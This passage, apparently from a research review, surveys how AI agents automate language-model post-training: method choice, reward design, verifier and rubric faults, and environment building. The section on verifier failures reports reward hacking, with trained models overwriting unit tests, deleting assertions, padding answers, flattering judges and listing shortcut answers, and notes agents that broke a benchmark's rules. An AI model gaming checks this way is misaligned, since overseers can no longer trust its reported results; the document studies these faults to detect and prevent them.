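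Online reinforcement learning has the most parts that can break. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) contrasts PPO, which usually runs four models and needs a lot of compute, with the simpler DPO and GRPO. It also notes that agentic tasks give sparse rewards and depend heavily on a stable simulated environment. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) argues for doing SFT first when a base model lacks specialist knowledge, because GRPO depends on the model's existing knowledge.

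Human teams often combine these methods. According to the newsletter Interconnects, DeepSeek built V3.2 by training six specialist models with reinforcement learning, distilling them into one model through SFT, and then training that model with GRPO on mixed tasks.

### Choosing from a menu

An early attempt to automate the choice of training method gave the agent very little freedom. *LaMDAgent* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o build a training pipeline by picking from a list. In each of 100 rounds, GPT-4o chose an action, software carried it out and scored the resulting model, and GPT-4o wrote notes for the next round. An action was either SFT on one of the available datasets or a merge, which combines the weights of two models into one. Each new model joined the list, so GPT-4o could build up a sequence of stages.

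In the first experiment, GPT-4o had to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. The best pipeline averaged 45.8% on eight tests, compared with 43.9% for SFT on all the data at once. The gain on the four mathematics tests was 3.7 points. When Yano and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's choices with random ones, the average on the three main tests fell by about two points, from 52.7% to 50.8%.

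In the second experiment, the agent raised an instruction-tuned model's accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 41.0% to 50.0% without hurting its ability to follow instructions, while SFT on all the data made both worse. But the search apparently optimised the same scores the paper reports, since the winning pipeline's search score of 0.655 is exactly the mean of its two final results, 0.810 and 0.500. Some of the nine-point gain may therefore be luck from picking the best of 100 attempts. The first experiment did use separate test questions, and its winner scored 60.3% on the search questions but 52.7% on the new ones.

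LaMDAgent showed that a language model, GPT-4o, can put supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stages in a useful order. GPT-4o wrote no training code, and the researchers fixed the learning rate and merge settings in advance. They also had to tell it to explore, because in early trials it kept repeating the same action. The framework could have included preference training, but the researchers tested only SFT and model merging.

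### What agents chose in PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench does not limit agents to a fixed list of training methods. Rank and colleagues examined the training scripts and found that every agent used SFT as its main method. None used PPO, and only one run tried DPO.

Only Anthropic's Claude models used GRPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks, all on the mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, where a program can check the answer. Opus 4.6 used it in 3%, and only on mathematics. Both always ran SFT before GRPO, as DeepSeek did for R1, and used a simple reward based on whether the final answer was correct.

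The extra stage didn't clearly improve scores. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest HumanEval score of any ranked agent, 42.4%, but Opus 4.6, which hardly used GRPO, scored far higher than Sonnet 4.6 on GSM8K (41.0% vs. 25.7%) and GPQA (25.5% vs. 13.8%). These averages can't isolate GRPO's effect because they mix runs with and without it, and Sonnet 4.6 attempted each combination only once.

Agents put most of their effort into improving SFT. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for each task, changing the data, formatting and hyperparameters. The agents differed in which weights they trained. GPT-5.3 Codex nearly always used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones to save memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two thirds of its tasks.

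Newer agents show little sign of using reinforcement learning more than older ones. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on all 28 combinations of model and benchmark and described how each one worked. GPT-5.4 ran many small experiments, such as LoRA on a few hundred examples, and merged models. The other approaches they describe are full SFT and distillation. They did not count methods systematically, so a few GRPO runs may have gone unmentioned. Their set-up also favoured SFT, because it gave the agents written guidance on training and datasets already on disk.

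### Distillation as a shortcut

In that comparison, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used a larger teacher model, GLM-5.2 used one in two runs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used one in ten. Six of those ten runs were on HealthBench or ArenaHard-Writing. In the published records of Claude Fable 5's runs, Gao and colleagues found distillation only on these two benchmarks.

Health advice and creative writing suit distillation because they have no single correct answer and a larger model can write many good examples. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used distillation most and had the highest overall score of the four agents, 36.4%, but its training attempts also succeeded more often in general, so distillation may not fully explain the score.

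PostTrainBench permits a teacher that runs locally, but Gao and colleagues warn that distillation may let an agent raise its score with a relatively simple strategy. That seems right, although expert teams use distillation too. According to Google's report on Gemma 3, which Hugging Face quotes, post-training relied on distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, so one of the official models that agents try to match was made this way. But Google also had to build the teacher, while an agent that downloads one relies on someone else's post-training. That is a practical way to improve a small model, but it doesn't help a developer whose strongest model has no better teacher to learn from.

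### A benchmark for reinforcement-learning engineering

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, built a test that makes reinforcement learning harder to avoid. Its six tasks fall into three levels, and each level adds a requirement:

- At the first level, the agent trains on fixed data, and rules determine whether an answer is correct.
- The second level uses a judge to score answers.
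- The third requires a closed loop, in which the target model acts in an environment and the agent's code collects its attempts and trains on them.

Each run begins in an isolated workspace containing a base model, task data, instructions and a grading API that scores the agent's submissions. The agent writes code, trains a model, submits it, reads the score and tries again until the budget runs out. Software records every submission and code revision, then compiles a report on the run. These records matter because the final score alone can't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning produced the gain.

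Chen and colleagues tested five agent systems and six driver models, which are the language models inside the agents' scaffolds. Supervised pipelines dominated even on this benchmark. Online reinforcement learning was the best route on only one of the six tasks, ALFWorld.

### The ALFWorld run step by step

*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) tests training methods on ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores. According to the paper, ALFWorld has 3,827 tasks in six categories, such as cleaning, heating or cooling an object. The model types one command at a time and reads the simulator's reply. To heat an apple and put it on a table, for example, it has to find the apple, carry it to the microwave, heat it and take it to the table.

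The base model succeeded on 5.97% of tasks according to the first version of the paper, and on 4.85% according to the revision. Both versions give a final score of 93.28%, so the gain is far too large to be noise in either case. The scores of 5.97% and 93.28% match 8 and 125 successes on ALFWorld's usual test in unfamiliar rooms, which has 134 tasks. A score of 4.85% would be 6.5 successes, which suggests that it is an average over repeated tests.

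**Warm-up.** The run started with SFT. GRPO learns from groups that contain both successes and failures, and a base model this weak would produce few of them. If every task had a 5.97% chance of success and the agent generated eight rollouts per task, all eight would fail in 61% of groups. The true share would probably be higher, since successes tend to cluster on the easiest tasks. SFT on examples of completed tasks teaches a model which commands the simulator accepts and the usual order of steps. If that raised the success rate on every task to 50%, fewer than 1% of groups would be all successes or all failures.

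**Online rollouts.** Next, the current version of the model attempted tasks in the simulator. This is the hardest part to build, because the code has to run many copies of the simulator, return each reply to the right attempt and detect when a task is complete. The human-built runs in *Depth Before Breadth* used four H100s. For each weight update, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, with up to 50 turns per attempt, for a total of 128 attempts and up to 6,400 commands.

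GRPO then compared the rollouts for each task and updated the weights. The code for this step normally has to separate the model's commands from the simulator's replies, because both appear in the same transcript and only the commands are the model's output.

**Resubmission.** An agent can repeatedly submit checkpoints to the grading API, compare each score with earlier ones and decide whether to keep training, change the code or stop.

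A score of 93.28% would be respectable for human engineers. In *Depth Before Breadth*, PPO reached 54.4% overall on ALFWorld and another method reached 86%, although the comparison is loose because the target models differ. The 93.28% result shows that an agent can get every part of an online reinforcement-learning system working together without human help during the run.

The gain covers both stages, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, and the SFT warm-up may account for much of it. Chen and colleagues first described the system as "an RL-only agent", which is hard to reconcile with the warm-up. The revised *Agent^2 RL-Bench* calls it "one RL-oriented run".

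### Why the same route failed elsewhere

The best gain on DeepSearchQA, a set of questions that require many web searches, was 2.75 points, which is within the evaluation's noise. An agent that submits several models and keeps the best could easily gain that much by chance.

Several differences between the tasks probably explain the gap, though the benchmark did not test them separately. ALFWorld repeats six kinds of chore, so a routine learned on one task transfers to hundreds of others, while research questions have much less in common. The simulator is also fast and predictable and gives a clear signal of success, whereas a search tool can be slow or return irrelevant pages. If the model misses a fact early in its research, the mistake may go unnoticed until the final answer is wrong. The warm-up is also harder for research questions, because a few example searches can't supply the knowledge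 and judgement that a small model lacks.

On the simpler tasks, SFT may have won because it was good enough. When the data is fixed and the answer format is known, a few hours of SFT can deliver most of the available gain, and the time needed to build a rollout system could go into better data instead.

The driver model also had a large effect. Changing the driver within the same scaffold raised the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points, so the scaffold alone did not contain enough know-how to make the training work. But some of the difference may be luck, since the revised paper reports large differences between single runs and concludes that stable reinforcement learning by agents "remains rare under fixed budgets".

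### Short budgets or unreliable engineering

One explanation for agents' preference for SFT is that it is a sensible choice when time and memory are limited. Training all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model with a standard optimiser takes around 64 GB, at about 16 bytes per weight. On an 80 GB H100, that leaves about 16 GB for everything needed to generate rollouts. Since SFT quickly fixes the base models' formatting, a good human engineer would probably start there too.

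The time budget explains why agents start with SFT better than why they stop there, since many finished with most of their time unused. GPT-5.3 Codex took an average of one hour and 39 minutes at its high reasoning setting, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. An agent with eight hours left could at least have tried a short GRPO stage on GSM8K, where the answers are easy to check and the base models already solve about a fifth of the problems.

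The other explanation is that agents can't run reinforcement learning reliably. The dependence on the driver model and the uneven results on interactive tasks support this. Many of the agents' attempts at easier methods also fail. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 made 586 training iterations across the 28 combinations, and 19% of them improved the model, compared with 49% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's iterations. An agent whose simpler experiments fail this often has good reason to avoid a more complex method, even if it has time to try it.

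Habit may matter as much as either. Rank and colleagues note that SFT code is common on the internet, and therefore in the agents' pretraining data, and that agents seem to treat the choice of method as already settled. Habit fits the scripts better than a careful budget calculation does, since the same agents repeatedly rewrote their SFT code without trying another method. Sonnet 4.6 often used GRPO, so the time limit did not rule it out.

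SFT is usually the right first step under these budgets, but agents stop looking for a better method too early, and most can't yet get reinforcement learning to work reliably when they try it. A fairer test would require agents to use both methods on the same task, give them several days, and repeat each run enough times to separate skill from luck.

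## Designing the reward

The difficulty of designing a reward depends mostly on whether the task has a known answer. For an arithmetic problem, the reward can be a few lines of code that compare the model's answer with the correct one. Agents can write this code, as the Claude models did when they used GRPO in PostTrainBench. For a task such as giving health advice, someone has to decide on the criteria for a good answer. Language models now draft these criteria, but their drafts are much less reliable than people's.

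### Kinds of reward

The simplest reward is an exact-match check, which extracts the model's final answer, compares it with a stored one and returns 1 or 0. *ReSyn* (2026) instead pairs each question with its own verifier, whose output is the reward. This works even when a question has many valid answers, as a scheduling puzzle does.

For programming tasks, the verifier usually runs unit tests, small programs that check whether the submitted code works as intended. The engineer can require every test to pass or give partial credit. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) rewards command-line tasks by the fraction of checks passed, because a pass/fail reward often leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. If each rollout has a 5% chance of passing every check, this happens in 66% of groups of eight rollouts, and at a 10% chance, in 43%. With partial credit, though,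 a program can earn points for the easy checks while missing the main purpose of the task.

Open-ended tasks often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model, called the judge, marks as met or unmet. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, score a response $y$ as

$$s(y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,v(c_k,y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight, and $v(c_k,y)$ is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 otherwise. Their weights are 5 for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. With one of each, a response that misses only the major criterion scores 6/9, or 0.67.

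A learned reward model scores answers without a list of criteria. Engineers typically train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. It can pick up qualities that are hard to write down, but its mistakes are harder to find than those in a rubric or a program.

Engineers often add smaller reward terms for correct formatting, suitable length or sound intermediate steps. These can help a model that rarely gets a full answer right, but each needs a weight.

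### When a format bonus outweighs the right answer

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) uses three basic rewards for arithmetic problems. The target model must put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It gets 3 points if both pairs are in order. It also gets 0.5 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, and loses 1 for each that is missing or duplicated. Finally, it gets 3 points for a correct answer and loses 1.5 for a clearly wrong one.

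| Rollout | Tags in order | Tag count | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all tags | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong answer, all tags | 3 | 2 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Right answer, reasoning tags missing | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

A neatly formatted wrong answer therefore scores higher than a right answer without its reasoning tags, even if the checker can still read the right answer. If a group contains one right answer without tags and three neatly formatted wrong ones, the mean reward is 3.125 and the standard deviation is 0.65. GRPO then gives the right answer an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong one +0.58, so the update makes the only right answer in the group less likely.

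Reducing the first bonus from 3 points to 0.5 would fix this case, because the right answer would then score 2 and the wrong ones 1. The problem also disappears once every rollout has all its tags, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the format points. The danger is greatest early in training, when formatting still varies and right answers are rare.

### Write, train, read the results, revise

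Engineers usually find such weights by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the process for simulated robots, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the rewards. Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-4 read a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and wrote 16 reward functions.
2. Software trained a controller with each function and measured the result with a separate success score.
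3. Software summarised the best run in text, including how each part of the reward had changed during training.
4. GPT-4 used the summary to write 16 revisions of the best reward.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, generating 400 candidate rewards in total. Across 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The comparison was demanding because the human rewards came from the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings had been tuned to suit those rewards. GPT-4 found rewards that were easier to learn from, but people supplied the success score, which defined what the robot should achieve.

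The method depends heavily on trying many candidates. In one Eureka round reproduced by *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), eight rewards for pressing a button produced controllers with success rates from 0% to 89%. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) likewise found that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. Elaborate refinements to the loop have added little. *A Bird's-Eye View* tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. Gains also shrank after the first rounds, probably because later revisions mostly adjusted the weights.

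### The same loop for a language model

Ahmadi and colleagues applied this loop to mathematical reasoning. Kimi K2, a language model, wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds. Software added each function to the three basic rewards described above, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps and measured its accuracy on GSM8K's word problems. Kimi K2 received a ranking of the functions before it wrote the next ten. The search took about 40 hours on one consumer GPU.

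The basic rewards alone produced a model with 43.8% accuracy. Adding the best single function raised this to 64.9%, and adding five functions together raised it to 66.0%. The best single function gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, whatever the answer is, and the basic rewards check correctness.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing among many candidate functions. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked them by F1, which combines the accuracy of the answers given with how often the model gives a readable answer. The average F1 rose only from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. One function from the second round already scored 0.779, close to the eventual best of 0.787.

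Three of the 50 candidate functions, including one that scored the length of the reasoning, reduced F1 to below 0.18. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute this to harsh penalties that applied whether or not the answer was right, and that dominated training before the model had found any behaviour worth reinforcing. A combination of five functions drawn at random scored 0.047. They take this as proof that the ranked feedback drove the gain, but because the draw included the worst function, the result mainly shows that one bad function can ruin a combination.

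They also used the test questions to choose the winners. With 1,319 questions, luck in picking the best of 50 would probably add no more than about three points, far less than the 22-point gain. The baseline is a larger concern. It was a fixed set of rewards with the lopsided format weights shown above, and an expert with the same 40 hours might have improved it just as much.

### Reward design in InnovatorBench

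In that search, prepared software did all the training. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two tasks in which they had to write a reward and also train a model with it. Each task came from a published paper, and the agent received the data and a working reinforcement-learning codebase without the paper's main innovation.

In the first task, agents had to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine, with exact match as the test. In the second, they had to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images to choose actions on computer and phone screens. Agents had eight GPUs for each task, with 48 hours for the first and 24 for the second. A score of 0 matches the baseline, usually the untrained model, and a score of about 80 matches the result people got when they reproduced the paper.

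| Agent's model | Search task | Screen task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 23.11 | 11.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the paper's solution | 0 | 30.13 | 15.06 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 6.47 | 3.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Poor reward ideas explain only part of these very low scores. Every agent scored 0 on the search task, where the obvious reward is an exact-match check. According to Wu and colleagues, GPT-5 got stuck in a rapid loop once training began and stopped early, GLM-4.5 passed wrong settings to its tools, and Kimi-K2 usually couldn't write correct code. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the paper's solution raised its average by only 3.5 points, although an experienced researcher could reach about 80% of the score with the same hint.

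These results are a poor guide to what current agents can do, because they date from October 2025 and an agent has since completed the much harder ALFWorld run described earlier. They also cover only two tasks, and they measure the ability to run training at least as much as the ability to design a reward.

### How verifiers fail

A verifier can accept a bad attempt (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false rejection). One that compares text exactly may reject "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2". One that searches the whole response for the right number may accept a response that lists every number from 1 to 100.

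When a reward function wrongly rejects good rollouts, the model learns less from them or learns to avoid them. The article *AI Trains AI* describes an example from ai-trains-ai, software engineer Dan Austin's project in which one model writes training plans for another. Austin credits Claude Fable 5 with all the code. The code that detected tool use checked the wrong place for a function's name, so a reward term with a weight of 0.4 never added to the reward in early tests. The unit tests missed the fault because their data was structured differently from the real run's. Rewards still rose during training because the model could improve on the other terms. Austin discarded the checkpoints and started again.

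Faults in a generated environment can have the same effect. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unverified web environments generated by a language model could be completed. Training on these environments gave weak results because their faults often caused the model being trained to fail.

False passes can become more common as training continues. If the target model happens to produce a wrong response that receives full reward, the update makes that response more likely. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cases in which models trained with reinforcement learning overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or ended a program early to get a passing score. In these cases the target model exploited its own reward, whereas the agents that broke PostTrainBench's rules were doing the engineering.

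*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared rewards on a task for which an exact checker exists. The target model had to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. Training with the exact checker for 150 steps raised the score on new cases from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Training with more lenient checkers taught the model to pad its explanations, since a long enough list of features is bound to include the right ones. In one explanation, it cited eight features when only three mattered. A reward for the outcome alone gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score fell to 0.714. A stricter or simpler reward is therefore not necessarily safer.

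### Measuring the faults

The most direct test of a verifier is to run it on attempts that people have labelled as good or bad. False passes lower its precision, the share of accepted attempts that are really good, and false rejections lower its recall, the share of good attempts that it accepts. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an agent built a camera-based reward that detects whether a robot has fastened a zip tie. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and set targets for precision, recall and speed. The agent then searched for a detector that met these targets. It could not train on the labelled test set or change how detectors were scored.

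A labelled set covers only the mistakes someone thought to include. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the verifier before training, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to find ones it wrongly accepts. The paper reports finding groups of such inputs in verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code. It also recommends comparing a permissive verifier with a stricter one and examining the cases where they disagree. An agent could do most of this work unaided if it had an independent way to tell which verifier was right.

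For some tasks, a small change to the problem exposes shortcuts. The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* has models find a rule that explains a set of labelled examples. A genuine rule might be that plants with purple leaves are toxic. A model can also take a shortcut and just list the answers (plant 1 is toxic, plant 2 is safe), which a naive checker accepts. The test catches this by renaming every object and checking again, because the list then fails while the genuine rule still works.

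At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 Nano gave shortcuts on 368 of 1,000 tasks, 331 of them in the harder half. The larger GPT-5 gave them on four, and many models gave none. The same loophole can therefore be a serious problem for one model and almost irrelevant for another. These are finished models whose training differs and is largely undisclosed, so the counts can't show that reinforcement learning caused the shortcuts.

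Developers of large models combine several of these methods. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), agents wrote tests for long programming tasks. The developers then used execution checks, audits of rollouts and adversarial testing to find faulty rewards before and during training.

### When someone must decide what counts as good

Open-ended tasks may have no exact checker to compare with. A rubric splits grading into smaller judgements, but someone has to choose the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each medical or scientific question. The models were given reference answers as a substitute for an expert's knowledge.

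*RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones on 100 pairs of answers in which the better answer was known. Two human evaluators picked the better answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. When Gemini was the judge, it picked the better answer 83% and 54% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%. The sample is small, but both kinds of judge scored about 30 points lower with Gemini's rubrics, so weak judging can't be the main cause of the drop.

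Common faults in rubrics are missing or overly generous criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether a response names the right capital, so a response that does this but gets another fact wrong receives full marks. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics captured the general intent of human-written ones but missed detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model expert rubrics for similar questions brought its rubrics closer to the human-written ones.

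Tkachenko and colleagues tried to find the faults automatically. Their pipeline drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak one's. It then writes deliberately bad answers to expose missing criteria, and removes criteria that favour the weak model or that an evasive answer could meet. The researchers ranked eight answers to each task with the generated rubric and again with an expert's. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.428, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

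An agent free to choose its own method, using the same model (GPT-5.1) in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, averaged about 0.32 across the four sets of expert rubrics. Single first drafts from the Rubricon pipeline did better, averaging 0.36. The guide to writing good criteria in the pipeline's prompts may explain the difference. On a separate test against people's preferences, the agent and the full pipeline scored nearly the same, at 59.3% and 59.8%.

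Even imperfect rubrics can improve a model. Tkachenko and colleagues used theirs to train Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,204 health questions. On 500 new questions, graded with physicians' criteria, the trained model scored 20.5% higher than the starting model and 4.5% higher than a model trained with the best competing method's rubrics. They did not train a model on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how much an expert would have added. The pipeline also had access to an expert-written example answer for each health question.

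Training puts more pressure on a rubric than grading does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

$$J=r_{\mathrm{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is the judge's bias, for instance towards long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Over many updates the noise tends to average out, but the bias does not. A model can keep raising its reward by increasing $B$, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models wrote lengthy assessments of their own answers to fool the judge.

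One way to detect this is to have a stronger judge grade the same responses. If the training judge's scores increasingly exceed the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found such a gap and narrowed it by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that any single loophole worked less reliably. The stronger judge's scores rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. But a second judge using the same rubric can catch only grading errors, not omissions from the rubric.

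*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, treating a lack of evidence as proof of no effect. An attacking model that answered 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

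Across 150 such questions, the attacker beat the rubrics of eleven recent models between 8% and 26% of the time. More capable models generally did better, and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate. These figures are not error rates for ordinary tasks, because Qin and colleagues designed the questions as traps and the attacker could read the rubric. They are also uncertain because they depend on which model checks for dishonesty. On a fixed set of 45 rubrics and attacks, changing that model made the measured rate range from 33% to 76%.

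Rubrics that followed a correct statement of what the evidence allowed resisted all 45 attacks on the hardest questions. To write such rubrics, someone first had to recognise that an honest answer would decline the request. *RUBAS* (2026) found that human-revised rubrics were generally stricter than generated ones, which suggests that human reviewers mainly tighten vague or permissive criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, and expect reviewing to take far less time than writing from scratch.

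## Building training tasks and data

Reinforcement learning uses up tasks, because a task stops being useful once the target model always solves it. Agents can already build thousands of environments, each with its own files, tools and verifier, but they find it much harder to make tasks of the right difficulty. They can match published methods when they choose or write data for supervised fine-tuning, but revising the data after seeing the results only sometimes helps.

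### What a training task needs

A training task needs an outcome that a verifier can check. The tasks also need variety, since a thousand refund requests that differ only in the customer's name teach little more than one. None should overlap with the test questions. Software can find exact copies and long shared passages, but a reworded test question is harder to detect.

The target model must also succeed at the task sometimes but not always, because under GRPO it learns only from groups of rollouts whose rewards differ. The table shows how likely it is that a group of eight rollouts will have differing rewards at each pass rate, which is the probability that a single rollout succeeds.

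| Pass rate | Typical rewards | Advantages | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | eight 0s | all 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | four 1s, four 0s | +1 and −1 | 99% |
| 1 | eight 1s | all 0 | 0% |

For a pass rate $p$ and a group of $G$ rollouts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts per group and a pass rate of 1%, only 8% of groups contain a success, so the model learns nothing from about twelve groups out of thirteen. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a task only if its measured pass rate is between 0.125 and 0.75, which means the model must succeed in one to four of six attempts. This test is rough, because a task with a true pass rate of 5% would still qualify about a quarter of the time.

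### Building an environment automatically

To train a model to handle refunds for an online shop, a pipeline would start by proposing a task, such as refunding a customer whose lamp arrived broken. Many pipelines base their tasks on real material. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from GitHub and the code changes that accompanied them. The pipeline in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also creates tasks by inserting bugs into existing code and writing matching bug reports. This guarantees that a solution exists, because the original code is one.

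Next, the pipeline builds the starting state and the tools. The shop needs a database of customers and orders, and functions for searching it and issuing refunds. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 1,000 environments with databases. When generated code failed to run, software sent the error message back to the language model so the model could correct the code. The environment must also reset, so that every rollout in a group starts from the same state. *LegoEnv* (2026) notes that two pipelines built on real online services, TOUCAN and C-World, cannot reset a task, and that they train only with SFT.

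The verifier for the refund task could check the database afterwards to confirm that the right customer received the right amount only once and that no other order had changed.

The next step is to test whether the task can be solved. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model writes the instructions, files, tests and a reference solution together, and the task enters the training pool only if the reference solution earns full reward. *LegoEnv* adds a check that the verifier rejects the untouched starting state. This catches a verifier that accepts everything, but not one that accepts a specific wrong result, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

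These checks matter because raw output is unreliable. The 500 web environments in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* had an average of 12.4 defects each, and fewer than half of their tasks were feasible. Automated checking and repair raised the share to 94.8%. *AutoGym* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by specifying the valid solutions and the verification criteria first, then building an environment around them.

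Finally, the target model attempts each task several times, and software discards the tasks it always or never solves. The pipeline has to repeat this step as the model improves. Some pipelines divide the work among several agents. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, a pipeline for software tasks in which separate agents build the environment, write the tests and write the problem statement.

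### Hitting the right difficulty

AutoDataBench tests whether an agent can produce one good task. The agent receives a task from an existing test suite and records of six attempts at it by the target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It has 45 minutes to write a new task that puts the model in the same kinds of difficulty, and it may run the target model on its drafts. Luo and colleagues score the result as

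$$\text{score}=\text{gate}\times\text{difficulty}\times\text{quality}$$

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight defects, such as a leaked answer or being a near-copy of the original with only names and numbers changed. Difficulty is 1 if the pass rate is in the accepted range and 0 otherwise. For quality, another model lists behaviours to target, most of them failures, and the agent doesn't see the list. A judge then checks how many of these behaviours the new task provoked. A task that provokes about 60% of them gets the full quality score.

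Each agent wrote two tasks for each of 24 originals, which covered terminal work, science and business software.

| Agent's model | Time limit | Usable tasks out of 48 | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 45 min | 9 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 min | 10 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 45 min | 7 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 min | 9 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
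| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 min | 5 | 0.097 | $4.81 |
| Kimi K3 | 180 min | 29 | 0.541 | $12.62 |

Difficulty caused most of the failures. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks fell outside the accepted difficulty range, while the tasks that passed both other checks covered most of the intended behaviours. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hit the range most often, with 12 tasks, but seven of them failed the gate. Staying close to the original task is the easiest way to match its difficulty, but it also tends to produce a copy.

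Kimi K3 produced three times as many usable tasks when given four times as long, which suggests that the agents mainly lacked time. An agent has to run the target model on a draft task, see how often the model succeeds and adjust the draft, because it can't work out the pass rate by reasoning. The extra time barely changed the cost per usable task. At about $12 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $120,000 in fees for the agent's model, before the cost of the test runs. Luo and colleagues didn't train a model on these tasks, so it remains an assumption that tasks which expose a weakness help to fix it.

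### Letting the target model adjust its own training

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the target model itself set the difficulty. Qwen3-4B had to plan paths for several characters on a grid with holes. They must reach their goals without colliding, so sometimes one has to wait for another. A generator makes the puzzles from 24 settings, three for each of the eight grid sizes from 3×3 to 10×10: the share of puzzles of that size, how much of the grid is holes, and how many puzzles require waiting.

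The process starts from random settings and runs for three rounds. In each round, the model trains with GRPO on 4,000 puzzles with two characters. Software then tests it on a fixed set of puzzles and counts its failures by type and grid size. The newly trained model reads these counts and proposes settings for the next round.

The baseline was the same model trained with GRPO on one random configuration throughout. The researchers tested both models on puzzles with more characters than either had seen in training. The table shows the percentage of valid answers.

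| Model | 3 characters | 4 characters | 5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 14.83 | 3.43 | 1.44 |
| GRPO, fixed random settings | 40.42 | 26.67 | 15.11 |
| GRPO, settings proposed by the untrained model | 45.21 | 27.62 | 16.00 |
| GRPO, settings proposed by the current model | 51.67 | 33.14 | 18.67 |

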